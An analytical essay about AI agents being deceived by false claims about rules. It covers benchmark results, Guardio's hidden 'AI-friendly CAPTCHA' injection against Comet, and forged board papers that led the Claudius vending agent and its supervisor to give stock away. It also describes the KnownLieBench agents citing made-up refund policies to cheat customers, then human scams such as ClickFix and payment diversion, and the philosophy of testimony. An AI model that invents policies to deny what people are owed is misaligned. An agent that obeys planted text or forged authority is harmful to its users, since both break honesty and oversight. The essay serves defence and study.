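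Telling agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome helped, but not enough. GPT-5.4 improved the most, with its outcome score rising by 0.21 for scheduling and 0.12 for buying, while GPT-4.1 hardly improved.

Microsoft also tested the agents against hostile counterparties, some using scripted attacks and others using strategies in the style of the coffee market. The benchmark's documentation, *Generating data*, describes one kind of attack in which the counterparty presses the agent to act without verifying first. Except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents rarely refused hostile scheduling requests. When GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash engaged, they got substantially worse meeting times. Their results as buyers barely changed, but those results had little room to get worse.

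These results pool different attacks, so they don't show how well the pressure to skip verification worked on its own. A buyer's score also can't go below zero, so a deal at the buyer's limit gets the same score as one that is worse than no deal.

An ordinary company's agent can also invent policies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a test called *KnownLieBench*, in which 18 models handle customer service for companies that would rather not pay what they owe customers. In one example, the company owes a customer a card refund, but its agent refuses, citing a made-up rule about opened packages. Each model must first answer a neutral question about what the customer should get, so a later denial is unlikely to be an honest mistake.

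Some models rarely lied when they had only a business incentive to do so, while others lied in several types of business. Counting both these lies and those told on instruction, citing a false policy was the most common method in five of the eight types of business.

The customer in this test is also an AI agent, and it can look up both the policy and its own case record. How readily it checks them depends on a level of trust that the researchers set at the start. The test is therefore useful for comparing how well different lies escape detection, but it can't show how often a customer's agent would check if researchers hadn't set its level of trust.

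### Forged documents at a vending machine

In *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025; also published by To Vima), Joanna Stern describes how journalists made false claims about the rules to an agent that managed real stock and money. For three weeks in late 2025, Claudius, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, ran a snack machine in the newspaper's newsroom. Its instructions were to make a profit, and customers could talk to it in a chat channel.

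Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. Around this time, it was more than $1,000 in the red.

Anthropic then moved Claudius from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise it. For a while Claudius refused to lower prices. Then Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, produced a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation devoted to fun, along with notes from a board meeting that never took place. According to the forged papers, the board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and paused all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these claims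 on to Seymour, who accepted them after the two agents discussed them, and everything was free again.

People who stood to get free snacks made these claims about which actions the business permitted. In Stern's account, the supervising agent got the news from the agent it was supposed to supervise, so it did not provide independent confirmation.

The case has obvious weaknesses as evidence. Nearly 70 journalists were trying to break the machine, and one spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. In effect, they tried many approaches and kept what worked. Anthropic and its project partner, the startup Andon Labs, thought Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its context filled up. If so, the forged papers may have mattered less than the weeks of chat before them. Anthropic's Logan Graham also said the model had fewer guardrails than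 the ones the company offers to users.

### Newer models

Wang and colleagues' GPT-5.2 result may not carry over to later models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes attackers that learn by interacting with a model, much as the profit-seeking counterparty did in the games. OpenAI has used such attackers in training each successive production model since GPT-5.2, which could make those models harder to fool with false rules. Nobody appears to have published a test of this by rerunning the games on models from the second half of 2026.

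Credulity scores from bargaining give less reason for optimism. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a language model rated how readily an agent believed a better-informed counterparty, on a scale from 0 to 4 with 2 as neutral. GPT-5.2 scored 1.91 as a buyer and 2.45 as a seller, GPT-5.5 scored 1.93 and 2.33, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.90 and 2.29. All three models scored similarly and were more credulous when selling. However, the scores cover only claims made while haggling, and a model could distrust a seller's praise for a car but still believe what the seller says about the payment form.

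Newer agents can still agree to a losing price even without being told a false rule. In an example from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over an item that cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. Both knew that some price would benefit them both. The seller opened at 70 and the buyer replied with 32. They then agreed on a price that would have left one of them worse off than no deal, and only a safeguard in the environment blocked the trade.

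## How social engineers misdescribe systems to people

People made up rules to cheat other people long before anyone tried it on an AI agent. In one scam, fraudsters put up a notice at a warehouse saying that the door was broken and that delivery drivers should phone a number instead of ringing the buzzer. A driver phoned the number, which belonged to an accomplice hiding nearby. Two men in work clothes came out with a trolley, grumbled that they were waiting for a locksmith, and took £10,000 of widescreen televisions.

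This was a stunt for *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series whose presenters tried common frauds on members of the public, filmed them with hidden cameras and gave the money back. In *Understanding scam victims* (2009), Frank Stajano, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson, one of the presenters, used the series to work out why these frauds succeed.

In pretexting, a social engineer invents a role and a situation that make a request look routine. The pretext at the warehouse included a claim about the site's rules for accepting deliveries. The driver never had to decide whether to trust two strangers with the televisions, because he was following what looked like the warehouse's own procedure.

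Good pretexts contain a lot of truth. Kevin Mitnick, a convicted hacker who became a security consultant, described posing as a law enforcement officer to get confidential records from a state police clerk. As Stajano and Wilson retell it, he built trust just by knowing the jargon, the procedures and the right phone numbers. Nearly everything he said about the system was correct, which made it easier to believe he belonged to it.

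### A fake login screen

Suppose a student sits down at a shared computer where the previous user has left a program running that displays an exact copy of the usual login screen. The student types a name and password. The program saves both, displays an "incorrect password" message and logs the previous user out, so that the real login screen appears. The student tries again, gets in, and blames the first failure on a typing mistake.

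A fake login screen leads a student to believe a false rule, that whatever is typed into the password box goes only to the operating system. The rule is plausible because the box looks right, and a failed login isn't suspicious when people often mistype their passwords. Looking harder at the screen would not help, since any program can draw the same box. The student needs to check for something only the real operating system can do, such as respond to a reserved key sequence.

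The presenters of *The Real Hustle* fitted the front of a real cash machine to a box in a busy street, with a colleague and a laptop inside. Customers put in their cards, typed their PINs, and read that the machine had a problem and could not dispense cash. They got their cards back and walked to the next machine. In a couple of hours the team collected the details of 25 cards. The fault message was itself a false claim about the system, and it gave customers an innocent explanation for the missing cash, which might otherwise have made them suspicious.

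Phishing puts the fake login screen on the web, where a criminal imitates a bank or another organisation to collect passwords. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 191,561 public complaints of phishing and spoofing, more than for any other internet crime. The reported losses were fairly small, at $216 million, but the FBI files each complaint under one type of crime, so a stolen password that leads to a larger fraud may be counted under another type. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reported another sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the third quarter of 2026.

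### A supplier's new bank details

In payment-diversion fraud, the attacker breaks into a supplier's email account, or sets up an address that differs from the real one by a letter, and waits until a customer has a genuine invoice to pay. The attacker then emails the customer's accounts department to say that the supplier has changed banks and payment should go to the new account. A clerk updates the details and sends the money to the attacker. The customer may not find out until the supplier asks why the invoice is overdue.

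The attacker poses as a supplier and falsely claims that a payment into a new account will clear the debt. The claim is plausible because suppliers do change banks and often announce it by email, and the invoice number, amount and due date may all be right. A completed transfer doesn't confirm the claim, because the bank can follow the customer's order exactly and still leave the supplier unpaid. Calling the supplier on a number the customer already had would expose the lie.

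The FBI counts this fraud under business email compromise, which also covers other frauds that use hacked or imitated business accounts. In 2025 the FBI received 24,768 complaints in this category, with losses of $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost more. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, roughly six times the average for all reported internet crime.

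Two of the FBI's 2025 cases involved the same bank account. In March, an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase when a scammer posing as the title company emailed instructions to wire over $1.3 million. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank had frozen the account after the first case, so it asked the Oregon bank to confirm that the payment instructions were valid. They weren't, and the Oregon bank recalled the wire.

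The owner of that account was also a victim. Someone running an overpayment scam had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. So the buyer needed to know whether the account belonged to the title company, not just whether it belonged to a real person.

### A CAPTCHA that installs malware

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as ticking a box or picking out the traffic lights in a set of photos, that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Attackers imitate these tests in a scheme called ClickFix to persuade people to infect their own computers.

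According to Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025), users usually arrive at the trap through a phishing email, a malicious advert or a compromised website. They see a box to tick to prove they are human or, in some versions, a fake browser crash. As HotHardware's *Microsoft Details ClickFix Malware Scam That Dupes Victims With Fake CAPTCHAs* explains, clicking it copies a malicious command to the clipboard without the user noticing. Further instructions then appear:

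1. Press the Windows key and R, which opens a box for starting programs.
2. Press Ctrl and V, which pastes the hidden command into that box.
3. Press Enter, which runs it.

The false rule is that a website can require visitors to start a program, paste code into its box and press Enter to prove they are human. The rule is easier to believe because genuine CAPTCHAs are odd and change often, each step is small, and most people have pressed all those keys before. A visitor who knows how CAPTCHAs work can spot the trick, because a genuine one runs inside the web page and never needs the visitor to start a program. A visitor who doesn't know this can still stop before pressing Enter and look at what they have pasted. UCLA Health tells its staff never to put code into that box unless they fully understand what it does.

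ClickFix has spread widely. According to the Center for Internet Security's *ClickFix*, the technique accounted for more than a third of the non-malware alerts from the organisation's network monitoring service in the first half of 2025. SC Media, summarising Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025, wrote that ClickFix had become the most common way for attackers to gain initial access to a system. The next edition of the report (Microsoft, 2026) still lists it among the techniques that keep people a "heavily exploited" way in. None of these sources counts the victims or their losses, and the FBI has no separate category for ClickFix, so its losses are hard to compare with the $3 billion from business email compromise.

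### Why people go along

Stajano and Wilson explain the scams with seven principles about victims, several of which overlap with the better-known list by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Cialdini's six are authority, scarcity, liking, social proof, reciprocity, and commitment and consistency. Not all of these have much to do with rules; the fake cash machine scam, for example, didn't depend on liking.

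Authority appears on both lists, though Stajano and Wilson call it social compliance. In one scam, Wilson pretended to be a policeman and told a man who had just paid for a car that it was a crime to buy goods he suspected were stolen. Wilson said he would check the story, ordered the man to stay in his chair, and drove off in the car. The man stayed there for more than 20 minutes. Stajano and Wilson argue that a stranger can more easily trigger a habit someone already has, such as obeying the police, than make them do something new. Organisations build these habits themselves. A bank's security department tells customers never to follow links in emails, and its marketing department then sends them emails full of links.

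The two lists treat time pressure differently. Under Cialdini's scarcity principle, people want something more when it is running out. Stajano and Wilson argue that urgency makes people act on a quick feeling instead of reasoning through their options, and they cite experiments on risk judgments. Suppose a seller falsely claims that the system will close in five minutes. Scarcity would make the buyer want the goods more, but even if it didn't, the claim would take away the time the buyer could have used to look up the closing rule.

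Distraction has no direct counterpart on Cialdini's list. Stajano and Wilson use the term broadly, to cover both a pickpocket's bump and people's focus on the task they care about, which is usually not the security check. The delivery driver wanted to unload, and the accounts clerk wants to pay the invoice before it is late. When administrators in Stajano's department blocked remote logins from any machine that users had not listed in advance, some users listed practically the whole internet.

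None of the seven principles is named for compliance with procedure, but several involve it. Stajano and Wilson observe that if the hustlers fit the scene, the victim "simply goes through the normal motions". Unlike obedience to an authority, this doesn't require anyone to give an order, and a notice on a door is enough. Under Cialdini's principle of commitment and consistency, people who have taken a small step tend to continue in the same direction, which may help explain why ClickFix starts with a tick box. The invented parser faults and "default" closings in Wang and colleagues' bargaining games also looked like ordinary procedure, but their resemblance to the messages used on people doesn't prove that models believe them for the same reasons.

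Stajano and Wilson could draw on several hundred filmed scams as evidence for the principles, but they acknowledge that nobody ran them as controlled experiments. Television producers also prefer to show successful scams. When the presenters set up a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one woman refused to give anything that could compromise her, and the producer cut her from the programme over Wilson's protests. The series shows that these tricks can work on ordinary people, but not how often they work.

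### Calling back

The standard defence against payment diversion is callback verification. Before acting on a message with new bank details, a clerk calls the supplier on the phone number in the company's own records, ignoring any number in the message, and asks them to confirm the new account.

A callback works because the attacker usually controls only one channel. Someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can answer every email confidently, but to pass a callback they would also have to take over the supplier's phone line or influence the person who answers it. The clerk doesn't need to be good at spotting fakes, because even a flawless email fails the check.

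A callback protects nobody if the fraudster supplies the number. The driver at the warehouse was deceived through such a call. Early episodes of *The Real Hustle* advised viewers who doubted a policeman to phone the number on his badge, but a fraudster can print a fake badge with his own number on it. Later episodes told viewers to look up the police station in the phone book instead.

Callbacks can also fail when the number is genuine. In another of the show's scams, a woman brought a parcel to a shop and asked the assistant to phone the manager. When the assistant called, the woman asked the manager whether he wanted the parcel. He said yes and hung up, but she kept talking into the dead phone as if he were agreeing that the shop should pay a £60 delivery charge. The assistant then gave her £60 from the till. The call had confirmed that the manager wanted the parcel, but the assistant never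 asked him about the money.

Incoming messages are even weaker evidence of who sent them. Stajano and Wilson describe a service that lets the sender of a text choose which number it appears to come from, so a stranger's message can appear on someone's phone under their husband's name. A patient attacker might also prepare for the callback by announcing a new phone number some weeks before the new bank details. If the clerk updates the records each time, a callback to the number "already held" will reach the attacker.

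Fraudsters can do the same with a physical test. One of the presenters, posing as a policeman, showed a barman a pen that wrote in green on genuine banknotes and in grey on forgeries. He then left the barman an ordinary green marker. When an accomplice came in to change three forged £20 notes, the barman tested them and all three passed. At a minimum, the person making a claim about the rules must not be able to choose or replace the check used to verify it.

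### The trusted path

The trusted path, the login screen's equivalent of a callback, lets a user reach the real operating system in a way that ordinary programs can neither intercept nor imitate. On Windows, the user presses Ctrl+Alt+Delete. Windows handles this combination before any ordinary program can respond to it, then switches to a screen that those programs can't draw on.

The student at the shared computer could have pressed these keys. If nobody had been logged in, they would have led to the real password prompt. With the previous user's program still running, they would have brought up the Windows menu for locking the computer or signing out, which should not appear on a machine waiting for someone to log in. A program can copy the login screen perfectly and still fail this test, because the keypress never reaches it.

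Pressing the same keys would expose a newer variant of ClickFix. Arete's *Click-Fix Attacks Now Using Fake Blue Screen of Death* describes a campaign against the hospitality industry that combined fake CAPTCHAs with an imitation of the blue screen Windows displays when it crashes. Windows stops running in a real crash and can't respond to the keys, so if the menu appears, the blue screen is fake.

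The check works only if the user starts it. A fake login screen can leave out the request for the key sequence, and people rarely notice a missing step. Many home computers don't ask for the sequence at login, so their users never form the habit.

A trusted path guarantees only that the user is connected to the operating system of the machine in front of them. It doesn't protect the user if an attacker has tampered with that system or, as with the fake cash machine, built the whole device. It also can't distinguish a bank's real website from a copy, because both appear in the same genuine browser.

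ClickFix shows most clearly that verifying a channel is authentic doesn't establish that the advice about what to type into it is sound. The box that opens when the victim presses the Windows key and R does belong to Windows, but the command the victim enters there comes from the attacker.

### AI browsers and the "AI-friendly" CAPTCHA

An AI browser contains an agent that can read pages, click and fill in forms for its user. In August 2025 the security company Guardio tested one, Perplexity's Comet, on scams aimed at people and on a version of ClickFix rewritten for machines, and described the results in *Scamlexity*.

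For the ClickFix test, the researchers imagined a scammer who sends a message in the name of a doctor's office, with a link to blood test results. The user asks the agent to deal with it. The agent follows the link and finds a CAPTCHA, which it should leave for the user to solve. But the page also contained text that people couldn't see and the agent could read. According to this text, the CAPTCHA was "AI-friendly", and the agent could solve it on the user's behalf by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could have used malware.

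The story about the "AI-friendly" CAPTCHA was a false rule claim that gave the agent a reason to think the normal restriction did not apply. Guardio stresses that, unlike a typical prompt injection, the story didn't try to confuse the model into obedience. The agent didn't need to judge whether the story was likely, because its standing procedure was to hand CAPTCHAs to the user, and a website has no authority to waive that procedure.

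Comet also fell for older tricks. Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, the agent refused or asked the user to complete the checkout. In others, it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order. There were plenty of signs that the shop was not Walmart, but the agent apparently disregarded them because they were not part of its task. If so, this closely resembles Stajano and Wilson's distraction principle. In a third test, Comet opened a link in a fake Wells Fargo email and helped the user log in to a phishing page. The user never saw the suspicious sender's address, and the agent's apparent approval gave them a reason to trust the page.

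Guardio sells protection against online scams and published no success rates, so these tests show only that the attacks could work on one browser in 2025. Guardio's more recent test, *AgenticBlabbering*, suggests that a refusal may not last long. Automated software kept revising a scam page that Comet had rejected, and Comet accepted a revised version in less than four minutes.

### Many attempts at little cost

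Some human weaknesses matter less for agents. An agent does not get tired at the end of a shift or feel rude for phoning a supplier about a routine email. If its developers tell it to compare every invoice with the stored bank details, it can check the ten-thousandth as readily as the first. This advantage has limits, however. The agent running the Wall Street Journal's vending machine may have lost track of its goals as its context filled up.

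But unlike many agents, people can remember earlier attempts to deceive them. Someone who gets the same strange phone call three times in a morning will become suspicious and warn their colleagues. An agent that starts each conversation afresh can't recall earlier attempts unless its developers give it a memory, so an attacker can try a false rule, change a few words and try again.

Suppose a false claim has a probability *p* of fooling the agent each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

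1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a probability *p* of 0.5% of succeeding, the rate at which GPT-5.1 lost money in Huang and colleagues' coffee market, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But the chance of at least one success is 63% over 200 attempts and more than 99% over a thousand. Unlike a con artist working on one barman in a pub, an attacker on an open marketplace may be able to try a thousand times, unless the platform limits new accounts or charges for each attempt.

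A deception that works on one user's agent may also work on others. A con artist who has fooled one barman still has to work on the next, but thousands of users may rely on the same model. Guardio points out that a scammer who has found a way to deceive that model can use the same exploit on all of them. Comet's inconsistent behaviour in the fake shop suggests that no trick would work every time, but a scammer who can repeat a trick with little effort can succeed even if it only works sometimes.

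An agent's skill at spotting lies is a poor last line of defence, even when that skill is considerable. A callback is more reliable. If the payment software refuses any account that the supplier has not confirmed on a known number, an attacker cannot redirect a payment by email alone, however many persuasive messages they send.

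## When someone's word is a reason to believe a rule

A clerk who calls a supplier back still relies on the word of whoever answers the phone. Most of what anyone knows about a system's rules comes from other people. A buyer on eBay learns the deadline for a counteroffer from a help page that an employee wrote, and an agent learns the rules of a bargaining game from a prompt that a researcher wrote. An agent that took nobody's word would know almost no rules, so it needs a way to decide whose word to accept.

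Philosophers call all such statements testimony, in or out of court, and hardly any of them doubt that people learn from it. As Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony*, even David Hume thought reasoning from testimony necessary to human life, and the dispute is over how and when people can learn from it. Reductionists, who follow Hume, think a hearer needs independent reasons to consider a speaker reliable before believing what the speaker says. On their view, learning from testimony reduces to learning by observation, memory and inference. Non-reductionists, who follow Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, think a hearer may believe testimony by default. Both camps make an exception for defeaters, which are considerations that remove or weaken a hearer's reason to believe what someone said.

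In the auction from Wang and colleagues' experiments, the item is worth 30 to each of the two bidders. Before the agent bids, another participant might write, "The system resets bids above 3 to zero." The speaker could be the rival bidder or a bystander who isn't bidding on the item.

### The argument for demanding reasons

One of the fullest modern defences of reductionism comes from Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

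1. Speakers lie and make honest mistakes, and on some subjects they do so often.
2. If a significant share of a group lacks some feature, it is irrational to conclude that one member has it just because it belongs to the group.
3. So the bare fact that someone said something does not justify believing it. The hearer also needs evidence about the speaker.
4. Hearers can often get such evidence.

How often people tell the truth in general is a poor guide to how often they do so in a sealed-bid auction, where they may be tempted to lie. Reid would have objected that false statements are too rare to matter. He thought that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because truth comes naturally and nobody lies without some temptation. If he was right, believing whatever one hears would be a good bet on average, but his explanation also implies that lies cluster wherever there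 is a temptation.

The principle about groups may also be too strong. People sometimes misperceive things, yet they don't have to establish that their eyesight is reliable before believing that there is a table in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces this comparison to Reid, who thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and naturally have some sense of when not to believe it. The comparison is weakest when a speaker has something to gain, because a lying counterparty can try another story if the first one fails, while a mirage doesn't change when travellers stop being fooled by it.

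The claim that hearers can get evidence about speakers has attracted the most criticism. Fricker expects hearers to stay alert throughout a conversation, often unconsciously, so that they would notice any signs of untrustworthiness. She does not expect them to investigate a speaker beforehand. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concludes from psychological research on lie detection that people who monitor speakers in this way form beliefs no more reliably than people who trust blindly. Other researchers interpret this evidence differently. The evidence is part of the study of epistemic vigilance, the capacity to judge a message by its source and content.

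Whether or not this kind of monitoring works for people, it looks less promising for an agent that reads text. The cues Fricker mentions are tone of voice and manner, which a typed message lacks. She also relies on expert liars being rare, but Wang and colleagues' profit-driven search was well suited to producing one.

Another objection to reductionism is that a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. One reductionist reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Tim Kenyon, is that the traveller can draw on the context. A passer-by usually knows the neighbourhood and gains nothing by sending a tourist the wrong way. This seems right, and it makes reductionism much less demanding than it first sounds, because a listener can rely on facts about the speaker's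 situation instead of facts about the speaker's character.

### Sincerity and competence

For Fricker, a trustworthy speaker is sincere, meaning that they believe what they say, and competent, meaning that if they sincerely say something, it is true. Somebody who is careless about most things can still be trustworthy about whether they have a headache. A generally reliable person may be untrustworthy when the subject is tricky or they have an emotional stake in it.

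She allows a hearer to assume that a speaker is sincere unless there are signs of deceit, which the hearer must keep watching for. The hearer may also assume that the speaker is competent, but only on matters people nearly always get right, such as their own name, where they work, what they ate for breakfast, or which familiar objects are in front of them. On any other subject, the hearer needs a specific reason to think the speaker would know.

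How an auction's software treats large bids is not on that list and is not much like the things that are. A participant could bid in dozens of auctions without learning how the software treats such bids, or could mistake a display fault for a rule.

### Coady's argument for default trust

Fricker sets out the main argument against her own view in numbered steps, and finds it implicit in the work of the Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady:

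1. People can and often do gain knowledge from testimony.
2. Hearers cannot, in general, get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So testimony can provide knowledge only if hearers have a right to trust speakers without such confirmation.
4. So hearers have that right.

One could challenge the opening claim by arguing that only careful hearers gain knowledge from testimony, while careless ones just pick up beliefs that happen to be true. Then the fact that people learn from each other wouldn't show that careless hearers are entitled to their beliefs. Fricker doesn't dispute the claim, because she thinks any sensible theory has to be consistent with it.

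She disputes the claim that hearers can't confirm a speaker's trustworthiness. Coady supported that claim with a regress argument. To find out whether Alice tells the truth, a hearer might ask Bill, but then it has to find out whether Bill tells the truth, and if it asks Carly, it has to check her too. And no one has time to personally verify enough history, medicine and biology to establish that people are generally right about them.

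Fricker accepts that nobody can prove from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, but denies that anybody needs to. The hearer needs to know only whether this speaker is trustworthy about this matter on this occasion, and can often find that out without assuming that the speaker is trustworthy. A person whose friend claims to have a new puppy can go and look, and after a few such checks has good evidence about whether to trust the friend about pets.

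This reply works for the auction, because an agent can compare a participant's earlier claims about closing times with the actual times without relying on anyone else's word. Fricker adds that every child starts out by simply trusting people and could not learn a language otherwise. An agent is in a somewhat similar position, since it has to trust its prompt before it can check anything else. But that doesn't give it a reason to extend the same trust to whoever writes to it afterwards.

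It also isn't clear that hearers would have a right to trust speakers just because they couldn't confirm anything about them. The justification for the hearers' beliefs might still come partly from the speakers. Jennifer Lackey's mixed view, discussed below, uses this possibility.

### Burge's argument from reason

Tyler Burge, in his 1993 paper "Content Preservation", tried to show that default trust has its basis in the nature of reason and doesn't depend on how honest people happen to be. He defended what he called the Acceptance Principle. As Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, states it, a person is entitled to accept a proposition that someone presents as true and that the person understands, unless there are stronger reasons not to. In outline, Burge argued that:

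1. An intelligible statement is, on the face of it, a sign that a rational source produced it.
2. A rational source is, on the face of it, a source of truth.
3. So a hearer may accept an intelligible statement unless it has stronger reasons not to.

*A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) describes the result as two default entitlements, one to rely on one's own understanding of the words and one to rely on the rationality of whoever produced them. Burge compared listening to remembering the earlier lines of a long proof, where memory preserves the lines without adding to the argument for them. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains that for Burge, hearing the words likewise makes a claim available to the hearer without adding to its justification. The comparison overlooks that a speaker can profit from altering a claim, whereas nobody profits when a person's memory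 alters a line of a proof.

Language models have weakened the link between intelligible statements and rational sources since Burge wrote about it in 1993. A program can now write a clear sentence about an auction's rules without anyone having considered whether the sentence is true. Burge claimed only that intelligibility is a sign of a rational source, not a guarantee, but it is a weaker sign now that intelligible text takes almost no effort to produce.

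A simpler objection to the link between rationality and truth is that it is sometimes rational to lie. Batoon calls this the rational deception objection in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*. Burge answered that a lie may serve the liar's interests but conflicts with another function of reason, which is to present the truth whoever benefits. Batoon goes further and develops the position that lying is never rational. Even if one of them is right about ideal reasoners, a hearer learns little from this about a speaker whose aim is profit, and the auction message would still have been false.

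Another difficulty in using Burge's entitlement as a policy is that an agent could be fully entitled to its beliefs and wrong nearly every time. Graham explains that the entitlement requires a capacity that works normally and is reliable in normal conditions, roughly the conditions in which the capacity developed. A hearer who enters a town full of liars keeps the entitlement as long as nothing gives them reason for suspicion. It is also hard to say what normal conditions would be for a language model, which learned from a huge amount of text that people mostly wrote for each other.

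Graham grants the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument, but he thinks Burge fails to show that it rests on reason alone. If the principle holds only because people are mostly honest and well informed, then whether it holds in a given marketplace depends on who trades there.

### Lackey's mixed view

Lackey argues against pure default trust with a story about aliens. Someone sees a group of aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, that says hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt this, but believing it still seems irrational because they have no reason to believe it either. They don't know whether aliens tell the truth, make jokes, or use English words to mean what English speakers mean.

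Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, answer charges of gullibility by requiring hearers to watch for defeaters. Fricker thinks this concedes the argument to reductionists, because a duty to watch constantly for signs of untrustworthiness is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker. She has a point, since both positions would lead someone designing an agent to give it much the same instructions.

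In Lackey's view, the hearer's justification depends on both the speaker and the hearer. The speaker has to be reliable in fact. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. A traveller asking for directions can easily have such reasons, but the finder of the notebook can't.

Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, observes that mixed views still suffer in various ways from the problems that led philosophers to propose them. An agent can't tell whether a speaker has met the conditions these views set for speakers. Two agents could have identical evidence and hear the same sentence, one from a reliable participant and the other from a careless one. On Lackey's view, only the first agent would be justified, and neither could tell whether it was the justified one. Her account may well be right about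 when a hearer has learned something, but an agent deciding what to bid can act only on the part about its own reasons.

### When the rival says it

Suppose the agent knows that the warning about bids above 3 comes from its rival. If the agent would otherwise bid 15, the rival would have to pay more than 15 to win, leaving a profit of less than 15. If the agent believes the warning and bids 3, the rival can win for slightly more than 3 and make a profit of almost 27. The agent's belief is worth about 12 to the rival.

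Fricker's hearer would not take the rival's word. The rival's direct motive to lie is a sign of possible deceit, so the hearer can no longer assume sincerity, and never had grounds to assume competence. Reid thought people lie only when tempted, and here the hearer can see the temptation. Burge's principle lets a hearer accept a claim unless there are stronger reasons not to, and the rival's motive is such a reason. Lackey's hearer has no positive reason to rely on the rival and an obvious reason not to.

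How far they agree depends on what it takes to defeat the default right to assume that a speaker is trustworthy. Fricker distinguishes evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from a circumstance that merely cancels this right. A conflict of interest usually only cancels the right, since rivals sometimes tell the truth about rules. A non-reductionist who required strong evidence of dishonesty could reply that a motive alone is not enough, since people believe shop assistants about the returns policy even though the shop would rather keep their money.

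A shop assistant who misstates the policy will probably face an angry customer with a receipt. A rival bidder who lies about an auction's rules gains as soon as the agent submits a low bid, and nothing in the auction penalizes the lie later. A conflict of interest is a much stronger reason not to rely on a speaker's word when the speaker profits from the hearer believing that particular claim. Economists have models of how much a hearer can still learn from such a speaker.

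A defeater of this kind removes the rival's word as a reason to believe in the cap, but it isn't evidence that there is no cap. An agent that concluded "my rival says large bids fail, so large bids must be safe" would still be letting the rival influence its beliefs, only in the opposite direction. The agent should go back to what it knew before the rival's claim, which in Wang and colleagues' auction was the public rules, and those contain no cap.

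Fricker recommends judging how likely a claim is on other evidence separately from how trustworthy the speaker is. She would not judge a speaker untrustworthy merely because the claim sounds unlikely, since that would count its unlikelihood twice. This advice is useful for agents because a strange rule about a parser can be real. The agent should discount the rival's warning because of who sent it and what they stand to gain, and should assess the strangeness of the rule separately.

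### When a bystander says it

Now suppose the same warning comes from a participant who is not bidding on the item and has no known connection with either bidder. A non-reductionist hearer may believe the bystander, since it has no defeater. Fricker's hearer may assume the bystander is sincere, but needs some reason to think the bystander knows how the software treats large bids. Lackey's hearer needs at least a modest reason, such as a few accurate earlier remarks from the same participant.

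Fricker's answer would change if the bystander instead wrote, "I bid 5 yesterday and the system recorded zero." People nearly always get recent events in their own history right, so the agent may believe that this happened. It would then have to infer the rule from a single case, and the bid might have failed for some other reason, such as arriving late. Asking "how do you know?" is therefore worth an extra message, because it can turn a claim about a rule into a report that the agent can judge better.

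Fricker's stricter view suits agents better, mainly because it makes the presumption of sincerity depend on the community. She thinks hearers may presume sincerity only because nearly all statements that seem sincere are in fact sincere. In a community where that was false, she says, people would gain much less knowledge from each other. An open marketplace could easily be such a community. A rival can open a second account and pose as a bystander, and one sender can give a thousand agents the same false warning, so that false messages outnumber honest ones.

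In Wang and colleagues' auction, a rival posed as somebody neutral by sending a "PROCTOR NOTICE". An agent that demands reasons only from known rivals makes this disguise effective. If it also asked why it should believe the sender was neutral, and how the sender would know the rule, it would see that the notice arrived through its rival's messages.

Demanding reasons can also hurt the agent. If the cap is real and the agent ignores an honest bystander's warning, it may bid 15, have its bid reset to zero and lose an item it could have won for 3. When the agent can look up the rule, though, it can check the warning instead of having to either believe or ignore it.

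### An easy check that nobody made

Suppose the agent believes the bystander about the auction's rules without opening the page that lists them, though opening it would take only a second. The agent may still be justified in its belief.

Lackey and others distinguish the doubts a hearer has from the doubts it ought to have, given its evidence, and count both as defeaters. An unread page may contain evidence against the bystander's claim, but its existence alone isn't a reason to doubt the claim, so it is neither kind of defeater. If a friend says the bakery shuts at six, you can be justified in believing it even though the opening hours are on the bakery's website. If an available check always removed justification, people with phones would rarely be justified in believing what they're told.

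Failing to check a claim matters more when the hearer already has a reason to doubt it. The agent that hears about the cap from its rival has no good reason to believe it, and reading the rules is the obvious way to get one. Fricker also remarks that when a lot depends on a claim, people are less ready to accept it without checking the speaker's credentials.

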